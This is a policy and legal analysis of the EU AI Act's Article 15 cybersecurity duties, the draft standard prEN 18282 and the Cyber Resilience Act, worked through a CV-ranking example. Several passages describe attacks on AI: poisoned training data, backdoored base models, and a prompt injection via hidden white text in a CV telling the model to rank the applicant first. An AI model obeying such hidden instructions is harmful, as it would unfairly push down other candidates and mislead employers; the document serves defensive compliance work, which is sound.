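# Cybersecurity requirements of the EU AI Act: defending high-risk systems against manipulation and supply chain compromise

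## What Article 15 requires, of whom and from when

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act bans a few AI practices, leaves most systems largely unregulated, and reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk systems, which fall in between. Article 15 requires companies that put high-risk systems on the market to make them accurate, robust against faults and secure against attacks, including attacks specific to machine learning, such as corrupting the data from which a model learns or crafting an input that misleads it. Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the earliest date on which it applies to 2 December 2027.

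### Which systems, and whose duty

Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first applies if the system is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I (those on medical devices, for example), and that product must pass an assessment by an outside body before sale. The Omnibus narrowed what counts as a safety component, excluding AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance unless a failure would endanger health and safety.

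A system can also be high-risk because of its intended use. In the amended text of the Act, compiled by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. A system with an intended use on that list is high-risk unless it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. A provider who relies on this exception must document the reasoning before sale and register the system. The exception does not apply to systems that profile people.

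A company might, for example, sell employers a tool that reads and ranks CVs. It built the tool by downloading an open-weight language model, whose trained parameters anyone may copy, and fine-tuning it (training it further) on past job applications and their outcomes. Annex III covers AI for the recruitment or selection of people, and the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as its example for the employment area. The Commission's draft examples for employment treat a matching and ranking tool as high-risk even where recruiters remain free to overrule it, because the scores are a primary input to their decision. A tool that only files the contents of CVs in a searchable database would be exempt, as would one that schedules interviews. The company's tool would count as high-risk under these examples because it scores applicants rather than just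 organising their applications.

These examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), dated 19 May 2026. The Act had set a deadline of 2 February. Comments were due by 23 June, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, but the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* later gave the closing date as 23 July. Formal adoption is to follow, with no formal timetable. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can give a binding reading of the Act, as SRD Rechtsanwälte point out. The guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk. The Act also calls for separate Commission guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which would cover how to meet Article 15.

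The duty to comply falls on the provider: whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. That is the recruitment company, even though nearly all of the model's parameters came from somebody else. The employer who uses the tool is the deployer, with lighter duties. The publisher of the downloaded model is not the provider of the recruitment tool, and what it owes the company is a separate question under Article 25.

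### Compliance as product safety law

The Act follows a pattern that the EU has long used for physical products. The legislator sets the results that a product must achieve, called essential requirements, and leaves the engineering to technical standards. For high-risk AI, the essential requirements are in Articles 8 to 15. The European standardisation organisations write a harmonised standard at the Commission's request. Once the standard's reference appears in the Official Journal of the European Union, a system that follows it has a presumption of conformity under Article 40, so authorities take the system to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The presumption does not extend to other requirements.

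Providers do not have to use harmonised standards, but those that don't must describe in detail what they did instead. As of December 2026, they have no finished harmonised standard to use for cybersecurity, because prEN 18282, the European standard meant for it, is still a draft. If standards do not become available, the Commission may adopt common specifications with the same effect. Article 42 adds two easier ways to show compliance, for cybersecurity only. One is a certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme. The other, which the Omnibus added, is through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for hardware and software products.

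Before sale somebody has to check the system against the requirements. This is the conformity assessment, and for most Annex III uses the somebody is the provider. The procedure, internal control, has three steps:

1. The company verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines its own technical documentation to see whether the tool satisfies the essential requirements.
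3. It verifies that the way it designed the tool, and the way it will monitor the tool after sale, match that documentation.

The company then signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and may start selling. No outside body checks the tool before it goes on sale. An authority can ask for proof later, and the company must keep the documents for ten years.

Biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that may need outside assessment. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. Without such standards, the maker of a face recognition system therefore needs an outside assessor, while the provider of a recruitment system still assesses itself, but with no agreed standard to assess against. The Commission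 has the power to extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses.

For Annex I products, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law and adds the AI requirements to it. Some of those laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by an outside body if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can still do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications for all of the AI requirements.

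### The wording of Article 15

The full text is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Paragraph 1 sets the general duty that a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. The preamble, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Recital 74*, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose, and Article 8 adds the generally acknowledged state of the art. A CV ranker and a surgical robot therefore need different levels of security, and the level required of a CV ranker can rise as better defences become ordinary practice. Because the duty covers the whole lifecycle, the design has to maintain that level after the sale, for as long as the system is in use.

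Under paragraph 2, the Commission must encourage benchmarks, and under paragraph 3, providers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires those instructions to also state the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system.

Paragraph 4 requires systems to be robust, meaning "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, especially where people or other systems interact with it. Measures can include backup and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs and affect later results.

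Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity, where someone causes the failure deliberately. The system must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Suppose a recruitment system ranks a good candidate last. If a poor scan garbled her CV, the failure falls under paragraph 4. If a rival candidate's CV carried hidden text that pushed everyone else down, it falls under paragraph 5. The recruiter sees the same bad ranking in both cases, and the provider may not know at first which paragraph applies. The defences still differ, because testing can estimate how often faults occur, whereas an attacker looks for an input that the tests missed and uses it again.

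Paragraph 5 requires technical solutions to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, whereas paragraph 4 requires as much resilience as possible. Paragraph 5 also covers vulnerabilities specific to AI, which come from the learned model or its data rather than from ordinary software. It lists five things for which a provider must, where appropriate, have measures.

Data poisoning is the manipulation of training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Model poisoning is tampering with a pre-trained component that is then used in training. Either can leave a backdoor in the model, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, to make the model err. Using one is called model evasion, and it leaves the model itself unchanged. Confidentiality attacks try to obtain a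 copy of the model, personal data it has memorised, or knowledge of whether a certain person's record was in the training set. The last of these is called membership inference and is one of the examples given in the preamble's passage on cybersecurity, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 76*. The Act does not define model flaws, the fifth item. The term fits poorly in a list of attacks, since a flaw is a weakness that attackers exploit.

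For these threats the provider needs measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" them. Prevention alone is therefore not enough, and a provider with no way to detect a successful attack would have to explain why. "Where appropriate" allows a provider to leave out a measure that makes no sense for its system. The list of threats is also open-ended. It does not name prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in a language model's input, directly or inside a document the model reads, to divert the model from its intended use. Prompt injection fits the Act's description of adversarial examples, inputs designed to make the model go wrong, fairly well. Even if a court disagreed, the general duty at the start of paragraph 5 would still apply.

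### What Articles 9, 10 and 11 add

A provider uses the risk management process in Article 9 to work out what is appropriate to the risks, since Article 15 does not explain how. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, adopt measures against them, and repeat the process as evidence comes in from actual use. Any remaining risk must be acceptable. The provider must also test the system before sale, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance.

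Only harm to people counts in this exercise. A company's usual security review starts from its own losses, so theft of the fine-tuned model would rank near the top. Under Article 9, that theft matters to the extent that it hurts applicants, for example by exposing their data or letting an attacker test manipulated CVs in private. An attack that causes the company no loss but quietly pushes women down the list of applicants would be the top priority.

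Article 10 requires providers to manage how they collected their data, where it came from, how they labelled and cleaned it, and what is missing from it. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 10 covers data quality and bias and does not mention attackers. But an investigator would also need records of origin and labelling to trace a poisoned entry, so much of the evidence on data poisoning will come from work the provider already does for Article 10.

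Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation that is ready before sale and kept up to date afterwards. It must cover any pre-trained systems or tools from third parties and how the provider used or changed them, the provenance of the training data, and dated and signed test reports. Annex IV's only line specifically on security is "cybersecurity measures put in place", and it doesn't specify how much detail is enough. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form. Under internal control, the provider itself examines this documentation, so a vague entry can go unchallenged until an authority asks to see it.

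### Four ways into the recruitment tool

An attacker could reach the company's tool in four places.

The training data is one point of attack. Past applications come from customers' databases, and many began as documents that strangers sent in. An attacker who can plant applications in those databases, or change the recorded outcomes, can make the model learn false patterns about who gets hired, which is called data poisoning.

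The base model is another point where an attacker could compromise the system. The company downloaded it and cannot tell from its parameters how it will behave. If someone tampered with the model before the download, a backdoor may survive fine-tuning and remain in the finished product. The Act's term for this kind of tampering is "model poisoning".

The system also relies on software packages to load the model, open PDF files and serve the results. A malicious or vulnerable package gives an attacker a way in that doesn't involve machine learning. Paragraph 5 does not list such packages among its AI-specific items, but the general duty covers them because it concerns the vulnerabilities of the whole system. The preamble (Future of Life Institute copy) also extends the provider's task to the underlying computing infrastructure.

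The last route for an attack is the submitted CVs, which anyone can send as often as they like and the model must read. An applicant might reword a CV until its score rises, or hide an instruction in white text on a white background telling the model to rank them first. The company can inspect its data, base model and packages before release, but its customers receive new CVs every day after that.

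### From when

The requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of a product law listed in Annex I. The Act's general date of application had been 2 August 2026. The European Union said it delayed the requirements because standards and guidance were late and national authorities were being set up slowly. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

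Under Article 111, the Act applies to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market, and it also covers later units of the same design. The company could sell its CV ranker to one private employer in November 2027 and go on selling the same version for years without meeting Article 15. Recital 177 treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Article 3 defines that as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. This definition is hard to apply to older systems, because a tool sold before the deadline need not have gone through a conformity assessment under the Act. A company that retrains such a tool every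 few months on fresh applications may therefore have no assessed plan to show that it foresaw the changes. The rule may also discourage providers from redesigning old systems to make them safer, because a redesign brings the whole system under the Act.

If a system is intended for use by public authorities, however, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. A version of the CV ranker for city councils would therefore have to comply by then, even if the version for private firms had no deadline.

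Under the Omnibus, the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, so Article 15 will not apply directly to an AI safety component in an industrial press, for example. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For the other Annex I products, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law already protects people equally well, and it may limit Articles 9 to 15 in those cases. Makers of medical devices, for example, do not yet know whether all of Article 15 will apply to them.

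The recruitment company does not have this doubt about the text, but it is unsure what would prove that it has complied. There are three main views. On the first, it should show that it has put in place AI-specific controls for each threat, as set out in the draft European standard. On the second, general product security law already covers most of what is needed, and a provider that satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act should not have to prove the same thing twice. On the third, providers should test for a stated level of resilience and report the result, because neither a list of controls nor a general security file shows how well a system withstands attack. This third view draws on legal criticism of Article 15, notably *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025), which identifies shortcomings in the article's provisions on both robustness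 and cybersecurity.

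## The case for controls specific to AI, as the draft European standard sets them out

Ordinary security work keeps strangers out of a company's servers and finds and patches known weaknesses in its software. The recruitment company could do all of this well and still lose control of its rankings. An applicant can hide an instruction in her CV and submit it through the upload form as the company intended. The virus scanner finds no malicious code, and the access log records a normal submission. The attack works because the model has learned to act on text and cannot reliably tell the employer's text from hers. Someone who plants false hiring outcomes in a customer's database may also have a valid account there.

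Repairs differ too. A developer can fix a bug in the software that opens PDF files by finding the faulty lines, changing them and shipping an update. The fine-tuned model has no such lines to change, so the company may have to retrain it, and retraining can shift the scores of applicants who had nothing to do with the attack.

A provider that has only ordinary security therefore has no method for dealing with most of the threats that Article 15(5) lists. The case for AI-specific controls is that somebody should give providers such a method, and that the requirements should be stricter for systems that can do more harm. This case assumes that providers already have ordinary measures in place, such as passwords and patches.

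### From guiding principles to a formal request

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, made an early version of this argument while the Act was still a proposal. Under the guiding principles in its *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), the requirement applies to the AI system as a whole and not directly to its components, such as the model. The provider should first assess security risks based on the system's design, then continuously combine proven cybersecurity practice with AI-specific controls.

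The JRC acknowledged that the known techniques for securing models have limits, but concluded that a system can still comply if measures elsewhere reduce the risk. The recruitment company could, for instance, reduce each CV to the text a human reader would see before passing it to the model, though the model itself would be just as easy to manipulate. The JRC also warned that such measures will not always be enough, and that compliance may not be feasible for some high-risk systems built on emerging AI technologies. A provider in that position could not lawfully sell its product. The principles therefore support AI-specific controls as one part of a security programme, not as a substitute for the rest.

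An assessor cannot check a product against principles this broad. The Commission asked for more exact standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced an earlier request from 2023. It lists ten subjects for standards, with cybersecurity separate from accuracy and robustness. The cybersecurity standard must cover every element of Article 15(5) and take due account of the essential requirements in the Cyber Resilience Act. All the standards must include, where applicable, testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". They must also focus primarily on the hazards specific to high-risk AI, which is the closest the Commission came to endorsing the AI-specific view.

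The request also defines the state of the art as what practitioners accept as good practice on the basis of consolidated findings, which need not include research that is still experimental. This definition limits what the standard can require. It can require the recruitment company to do what competent firms already do, but it can't easily require a defence that exists only in a conference paper, even if nothing else stops the attack.

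### The method in prEN 18282

The result so far is prEN 18282, a draft of about 55 pages from May 2026, published as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It was written by a working group of JTC 21, the two organisations' joint committee on AI. The contents list, introduction, scope and some of the definitions are free to read, but clauses 5 to 12, which hold the requirements, are for sale. The contents list still shows the order in which a provider is to work. The recruitment examples below illustrate its headings and are not rules from the draft.

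After a clause on the overall framework, the draft standard turns first to the system's circumstances and its assets, which are the things an attacker might want to steal, change or break. An annex lists the assets specific to AI, and it is normative, which means it is part of the requirements. A conventional inventory at the recruitment company would list servers, source code and customer accounts, but could easily omit the recorded hiring outcomes, the downloaded base model and the standing instructions on how the model should score. Circumstances include how and where the system operates. A ranker behind a public job portal, where anyone can send a hundred CVs, faces more attackers than the same ranker used for internal promotions, so it needs more protection.

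Clauses 7, 8 and 9 deal with vulnerabilities, threats and risks, terms that people often use interchangeably. In a hiring system, a vulnerability is that the model follows instructions anywhere in its input. A threat is that an applicant might hide an instruction in a CV. The risk combines the likelihood of that happening with the harm it would do, for example to a better candidate who never gets an interview. The clauses on vulnerabilities and threats each end with a subclause that links the two to each other and to the measures. An assessor should therefore be able to trace any measure in the file to the weakness it addresses.

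The published definitions leave some doubt about whose harm counts. The drafters use the Act's definition of "risk", which is the probability and severity of harm. They adapt their definition of "cybersecurity risk" from the Cyber Resilience Act, where it concerns loss or disruption caused by an incident. They also add a note about harm to an organisation, based on an international information security standard. A company that used the cybersecurity definition could put its own losses first, although Article 9 covers only harm to people.

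The drafters may have dealt with this in clause 9, which has a subclause linking cybersecurity risks to the system's other risk controls. If they have not, the standard could be denied official approval. The European Commission has already found ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management, unsuitable for Article 17, partly because that standard uses a fundamentally different concept of risk. The Commission explained this in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

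Clause 10, on measures, is the longest of the requirements clauses. It applies the five verbs in Article 15(5) (prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control) to each of the five items the Article names (data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws). Each of the 25 combinations has its own subclause. The draft defines detection as identifying an attack, or an attempted attack, in training, deployment or operation. It defines control as limiting or containing the consequences over time, which helps to explain the Act's phrase "control for". The draft also defines data poisoning more broadly than the Act does, including tampering with data that the system looks up while in use.

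A grid makes gaps easy to see. A company that had spent its whole budget on vetting training data would fill one box in the row for data poisoning and leave four empty. Here is how the recruitment company might fill in that row.

| Kind of measure | Illustration for data poisoning (not text from prEN 18282) |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Take hiring outcomes only from customers' own records, log who entered or changed each one, and cap the share of training data that any one customer supplies |
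| Detect | Before each retraining, search for batches of near-identical applications and for outcomes that someone changed long after the decision; compare how the old and new models rank a fixed set of CVs |
| Respond | Stop the release or return to the previous version, set the suspect records aside and warn the employers affected |
| Resolve | Remove the records, close the route by which they came in, retrain from a clean copy and test again |
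| Control | Have recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked CVs, so that poisoning that nobody has noticed does less damage |

How often such checks would catch a careful attacker is an empirical question that filling in the grid doesn't answer.

Clause 10.6, on threats related to generative models, including large language models, is outside the grid. The definitions cover both direct and indirect prompt injection. An instruction hidden in a CV is indirect, because the recruiter using the tool did not type it. The drafters had reason to treat prompt injection separately, since they define an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, and a whole added paragraph is not small. They also fill a gap by including prompt injection, which the Act's own list omits.

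But clause 10.6 has no subclauses for the five kinds of measure and takes up about a page at most, whereas data poisoning gets more than two. Length proves little about content, but the recruitment company sells a language model that reads strangers' documents, and the threat it is most exposed to falls under the least structured part of clause 10.

Clause 11 covers testing, with separate headings for resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and red-team testing, in which testers play the attacker. One subclause covers the points in a system's life that trigger tests, and another covers what testers assume the attacker knows. That assumption can determine the result. For example, the recruitment company fine-tuned a public model, so an attacker can download the same base model and practise on it. If testers assumed the attacker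 had no knowledge of the model, the product would look safer than it is.

Clause 12, on documentation, follows the same sequence of circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests, and adds the instructions for use. Annex IV of the Act has a single line on security. If a provider documented its work in the order of Clause 12, an authority could check and dispute the reasoning at each step, which is probably the draft's biggest practical advantage over the Act alone.

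### Scope, alternative measures and residual risk

The draft standard keeps its focus by leaving conventional cybersecurity, such as the security of servers and software, out of scope. According to its introduction, conventional cybersecurity still applies, and other standards and established practice typically cover it. But the draft has no normative references, so it does not make any other standard compulsory.

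The legal drawback is that the presumption of conformity would not extend to conventional security. If someone got in through a flawed PDF package and rewrote the scores, the recruitment company would need other evidence that it had protected its software, even if it had followed prEN 18282 in full. The boundary between conventional and AI-specific security is also hard to draw, because an attacker may use a stolen password to plant the false hiring outcomes that later poison the model.

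The Commission asked for a standard that covers all of Article 15(5), but its request allows partial coverage if an annex states what is missing. The draft has an annex on its relationship to the Act. Standards for the conventional part are only starting to appear. The first one supporting the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

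The draft also lets a provider replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with an alternative measure, if the provider can justify the choice in its technical documentation. The drafters reason that AI security techniques are not equally mature, or even available, for every type of system. That seems right, because a method that works for a small image classifier may not exist for a large language model, and a standard that required it would in effect ban the language model. The JRC's idea that other measures can make up for a weak model also needs a rule of this kind.

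Yet under internal control, the provider that writes the justification also assesses it. How strict the rule is will depend largely on whether "reasonably attainable" refers to what the field can do or to what the provider can afford. The JRC expected that some systems might fail the requirement altogether, but a generous reading of this rule would make that very rare.

Finally, the drafters accept that some risk will remain. They aim for appropriate resilience and don't guarantee protection against all attacks, so one successful attack would not in itself show that a provider had failed to follow the standard. No provider could meet a stricter rule, and Article 9 also allows residual risk if it is acceptable. But the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, while the applicants bear it. Attackers also repeat what works, so a low success rate can still affect many decisions. A hidden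 phrase that succeeds with one CV in a hundred may look tolerable in a test report, but if ten thousand applicants copy it from a careers website, about a hundred of them will move ahead of other candidates.

### How objective the criteria can be

In the scope clause, the drafters promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. The European Commission will review the final text against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, which it described to the Ombudsman. Under this checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. The draft looks fairly sound on the last point because it puts its recommended organisational controls in an annex that is only informative.

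The other two points are harder to judge. Two assessors could agree on whether the company had listed its assets, chosen measures for each box and run a test against a stated kind of attacker. They could also repeat the test and get about the same figure. They would find it harder to agree on whether the figure was good enough. If one provider decides in advance to accept a 5 per cent success rate for hidden instructions and measures 4 per cent, while a competitor decides in advance to accept 25 per cent and measures 20 per cent, both pass. An assessor who thinks 20 per cent is too high needs a limit from outside the provider's own file.

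The draft has a subclause on acceptance criteria, but it shares a single page with four other headings, so it probably leaves the provider to set limits for each attack and each type of system. The provider also has discretion to justify alternatives and accept residual risk. Commission and JRC officials reviewed all the draft AI Act standards in February 2025 and found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems. The May 2026 text may be better in this respect.

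One standard has to serve CV rankers, exam graders and border-control systems, so a defender of the draft could argue that any common limit would be too strict for some and too lax for others. The Commission also asked for a range of solutions that manufacturers can choose from according to the system's purpose. This is a good argument for a general standard, but the Commission's request also allows specifications for particular sectors, and those could contain limits. For now, the promise of objective criteria is credible for the steps a provider takes but doubtful for the level of security it reaches.

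### Who writes the standard and who can read it

Other critics object to how such standards are made. Casarosa (2024), in *The risk of unreliable standards*, argued that the Act relies on standards without ensuring that they are detailed, transparent and up to date. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has only an advisory role. CEN and CENELEC receive the Commission's standardisation requests and also sit on the forum it consults about them. Casarosa also criticised Article 15 for leaving out attacks on systems already in use, such as model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model by observing its outputs.

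The complaint about model extraction largely no longer applies, because the final Article 15(5) lists confidentiality attacks and prEN 18282 gives them a full row of the grid, with model extraction included. On keeping the standard up to date, the draft has a heading on the evolution of threats in a guidance annex, but this is not a timetable for revision. CEN and CENELEC still have a double role.

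In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards and that the public cannot find out whom the experts represent. When opening the inquiry, the Ombudsman noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to address "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. One such choice is how much residual risk job applicants should have to bear.

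The Commission defended the process, arguing that the work needs people with industry expertise and that a conflict-of-interest rule like the one for its own expert groups would shut out companies that provide AI systems. It pointed to a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The EU also funds organisations that represent consumers, trade unions, small businesses and environmental groups in standard-setting, and anyone may comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

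These are reasonable points, but outsiders can't verify the claim about membership. The survey results are on a platform that requires a login, and the European Commission holds no official statistics on who takes part. The Commission also seems to oversee the cybersecurity work less closely than the presence of seven of its officials as committee observers suggests. It describes two of them as less active, including the one from the cybersecurity policy unit.

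The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, according to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She also suggested ways to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, which her office publicised on 27 November in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). It is unclear how far the Commission can insist on such changes. In a letter of 30 April, Anjinho (2026) had asked to discuss whether it has legal instruments to require more openness. The decision refers to encouraging the standards bodies, which suggests that the Commission would have to rely on persuasion.

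A related complaint is that readers must pay for access. The catalogue entry for prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, offers the full draft as a paid download. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission takes this to apply only after the Official Journal has cited a standard, since an uncited standard has no legal effect. Until then it will refuse requests for the preparatory documents, to protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This position is legally coherent, but it means that a group representing job applicants, for example, gains a right to see the text only once it is too late to influence it.

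### Delay and present status

For providers, the most pressing objection is delay. In its request of 23 June 2025, the Commission gave CEN and CENELEC until 31 August, less than ten weeks, to deliver standards that were already late. By November the board that oversees their technical work had adopted two decisions to support JTC 21, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In the catalogue, prEN 18282 was due to go out for public enquiry on 27 August 2025, but it went out on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late.

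The catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date. Before then, the national members must formally vote on the text, and CEN and CENELEC must ratify it. The Commission must then assess the standard before citing it in the Official Journal. The request expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven weeks after the listed date, so further delay might force the Commission to extend or replace the request, as it did in 2025. Even if the standard is published on time, providers of Annex III systems will have less than eleven months before Article 15 starts to apply to them.

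EN 18286:2026 was the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI to have its reference published in the Official Journal. The Commission announced the publication on 19 October 2026, as reported in Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard covers quality management, so it doesn't settle what a provider must do about cybersecurity.

The Commission could write common specifications itself, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Common specifications might arrive sooner, but Casarosa considers the procedure for them even less open than ordinary standard-setting, because the Commission need only consult the advisory forum before deciding the content alone. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to speed up standard-setting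 and give smaller companies more say, as described in EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Those changes will probably come too late for prEN 18282.

In the meantime, the recruitment company can buy the draft and work through its steps. The cover carries a warning that the text may change without notice, and following the draft gives no presumption of conformity.

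## The case for relying on general product security law

The recruitment company may be able to prove compliance without using prEN 18282. If it sells its CV ranker as software that employers install on their own computers, the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers it too. Under certain conditions, a high-risk AI system that meets the CRA's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

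The CRA has been in force since December 2024. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* gives baby monitors, smartwatches and apps as examples. The CRA puts its main duties on the manufacturer, which for the CV ranker is the company the AI Act calls the provider.

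The CRA's essential requirements are in its Annex I. Under Part I, the manufacturer must make the product as secure as the risks require, ship it with safe default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect its data against unauthorised changes, and limit the points at which an attacker could get in. Part II covers vulnerability handling and requires the manufacturer to keep a list of software components, fix weaknesses promptly, test regularly and distribute updates securely.

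A company that complies with general product security law has already assessed its risks, tested its product and signed a declaration. Repeating this work in different terms for the AI Act would cost money and might not make any job applicant safer. A company that keeps two separate files can also miss an attack that spans both, such as the use of a stolen password to plant false hiring outcomes. A single assessment would cover the whole attack.

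Supporters of this view can also argue that most real intrusions use ordinary weaknesses. Someone who wants to change the rankings doesn't need to understand machine learning if an administrator's password is for sale or the PDF package is out of date. Such weaknesses are also becoming easier to exploit. In June 2026 the Commission told its expert group on the CRA that new frontier AI models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities (European Commission, minutes of the *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity*, 2026).

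This is a good reason to fix ordinary weaknesses first, but it doesn't show that attacks on models are rare. Intrusion records mostly contain what ordinary security tools detect. Those tools don't detect hidden text in a CV, so applicants could be using it every day without anyone recording an incident.

The CRA is also stricter than the draft AI standard, prEN 18282, in some respects. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Commission's guidance says that manufacturers may not decide how much risk is acceptable based on their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available measures cannot deal with a risk adequately, a manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose, whereas prEN 18282 lets a provider justify an alternative when a technique is "not reasonably attainable". The CRA also requires manufacturers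 to revise their tests as new threats appear, and to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years unless the product is likely to be used for less time.

### The legal route, step by step

The route starts in Article 12 of the CRA, which Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024) reproduces together with recital 51. The product must fall within the scope of the CRA and be high-risk under Article 6 of the AI Act. Article 12(1) then sets three conditions:

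1. The product fulfils the essential requirements in Part I of Annex I.
2. The manufacturer's processes comply with Part II.
3. The EU declaration of conformity issued under the CRA demonstrates that the product achieves the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

If the ranker meets all three conditions, the law treats it as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This does not extend to accuracy and robustness, so a ranker that mishandles badly scanned CVs can still breach Article 15(4) even if it complies with the CRA.

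The AI Act's preamble describes the same route in *Recital 77* (AI Act Service Desk). The route is optional, since providers "may" use it, but a product within the CRA's scope must comply with the CRA either way. The company chooses only whether to use its CRA work as proof for Article 15 as well.

Recital 77 also states that a CRA risk assessment used for this purpose should consider attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the system's use, behaviour or performance, such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Where relevant, it should also consider risks to fundamental rights, so that it covers risks to the applicants as well as to the employers who buy the ranker. Recital 51 of the CRA has almost the same wording. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they do not create duties of their own.

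The Digital Omnibus on AI put the rule into the body of the AI Act. Article 1(18) of the Omnibus added Article 42(3), which gives a system the benefit if it falls within the scope of the CRA and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the CRA. Article 42(3) therefore sets no new test. The European Union explained in recital 19 of the Omnibus that it wanted to make the existing rule more visible without changing how the two laws interact.

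Article 42(3) differs from Article 12 in two small ways. It has no rules on who assesses the product, so a provider still has to look those up in the CRA. It also took effect earlier than Article 12. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the new provision starts to apply. That is the AI Act's general date of application, which the Omnibus left in place for Article 42, although nobody needs the provision until Article 15 applies.

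### Who carries out the assessment

As a rule, the provider follows the AI Act's procedure for both laws. For the CV ranker, that procedure is internal control, so the company checks its own product against both the AI Act and Annex I of the CRA. If the AI Act requires a notified body, as it may for biometric systems, the same body can also check the CRA requirements, provided the authorities have assessed it against the CRA's criteria for notified bodies.

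Important and critical products are the exception. The CRA lists them separately because a failure in one can endanger many other systems. Important products include browsers, password managers and network management systems, while smartcards are among the critical products. If the AI Act would allow internal control for such a product but the CRA requires a stricter procedure, the provider must follow the CRA's procedure for cybersecurity. Internal control still applies to the AI Act's other requirements.

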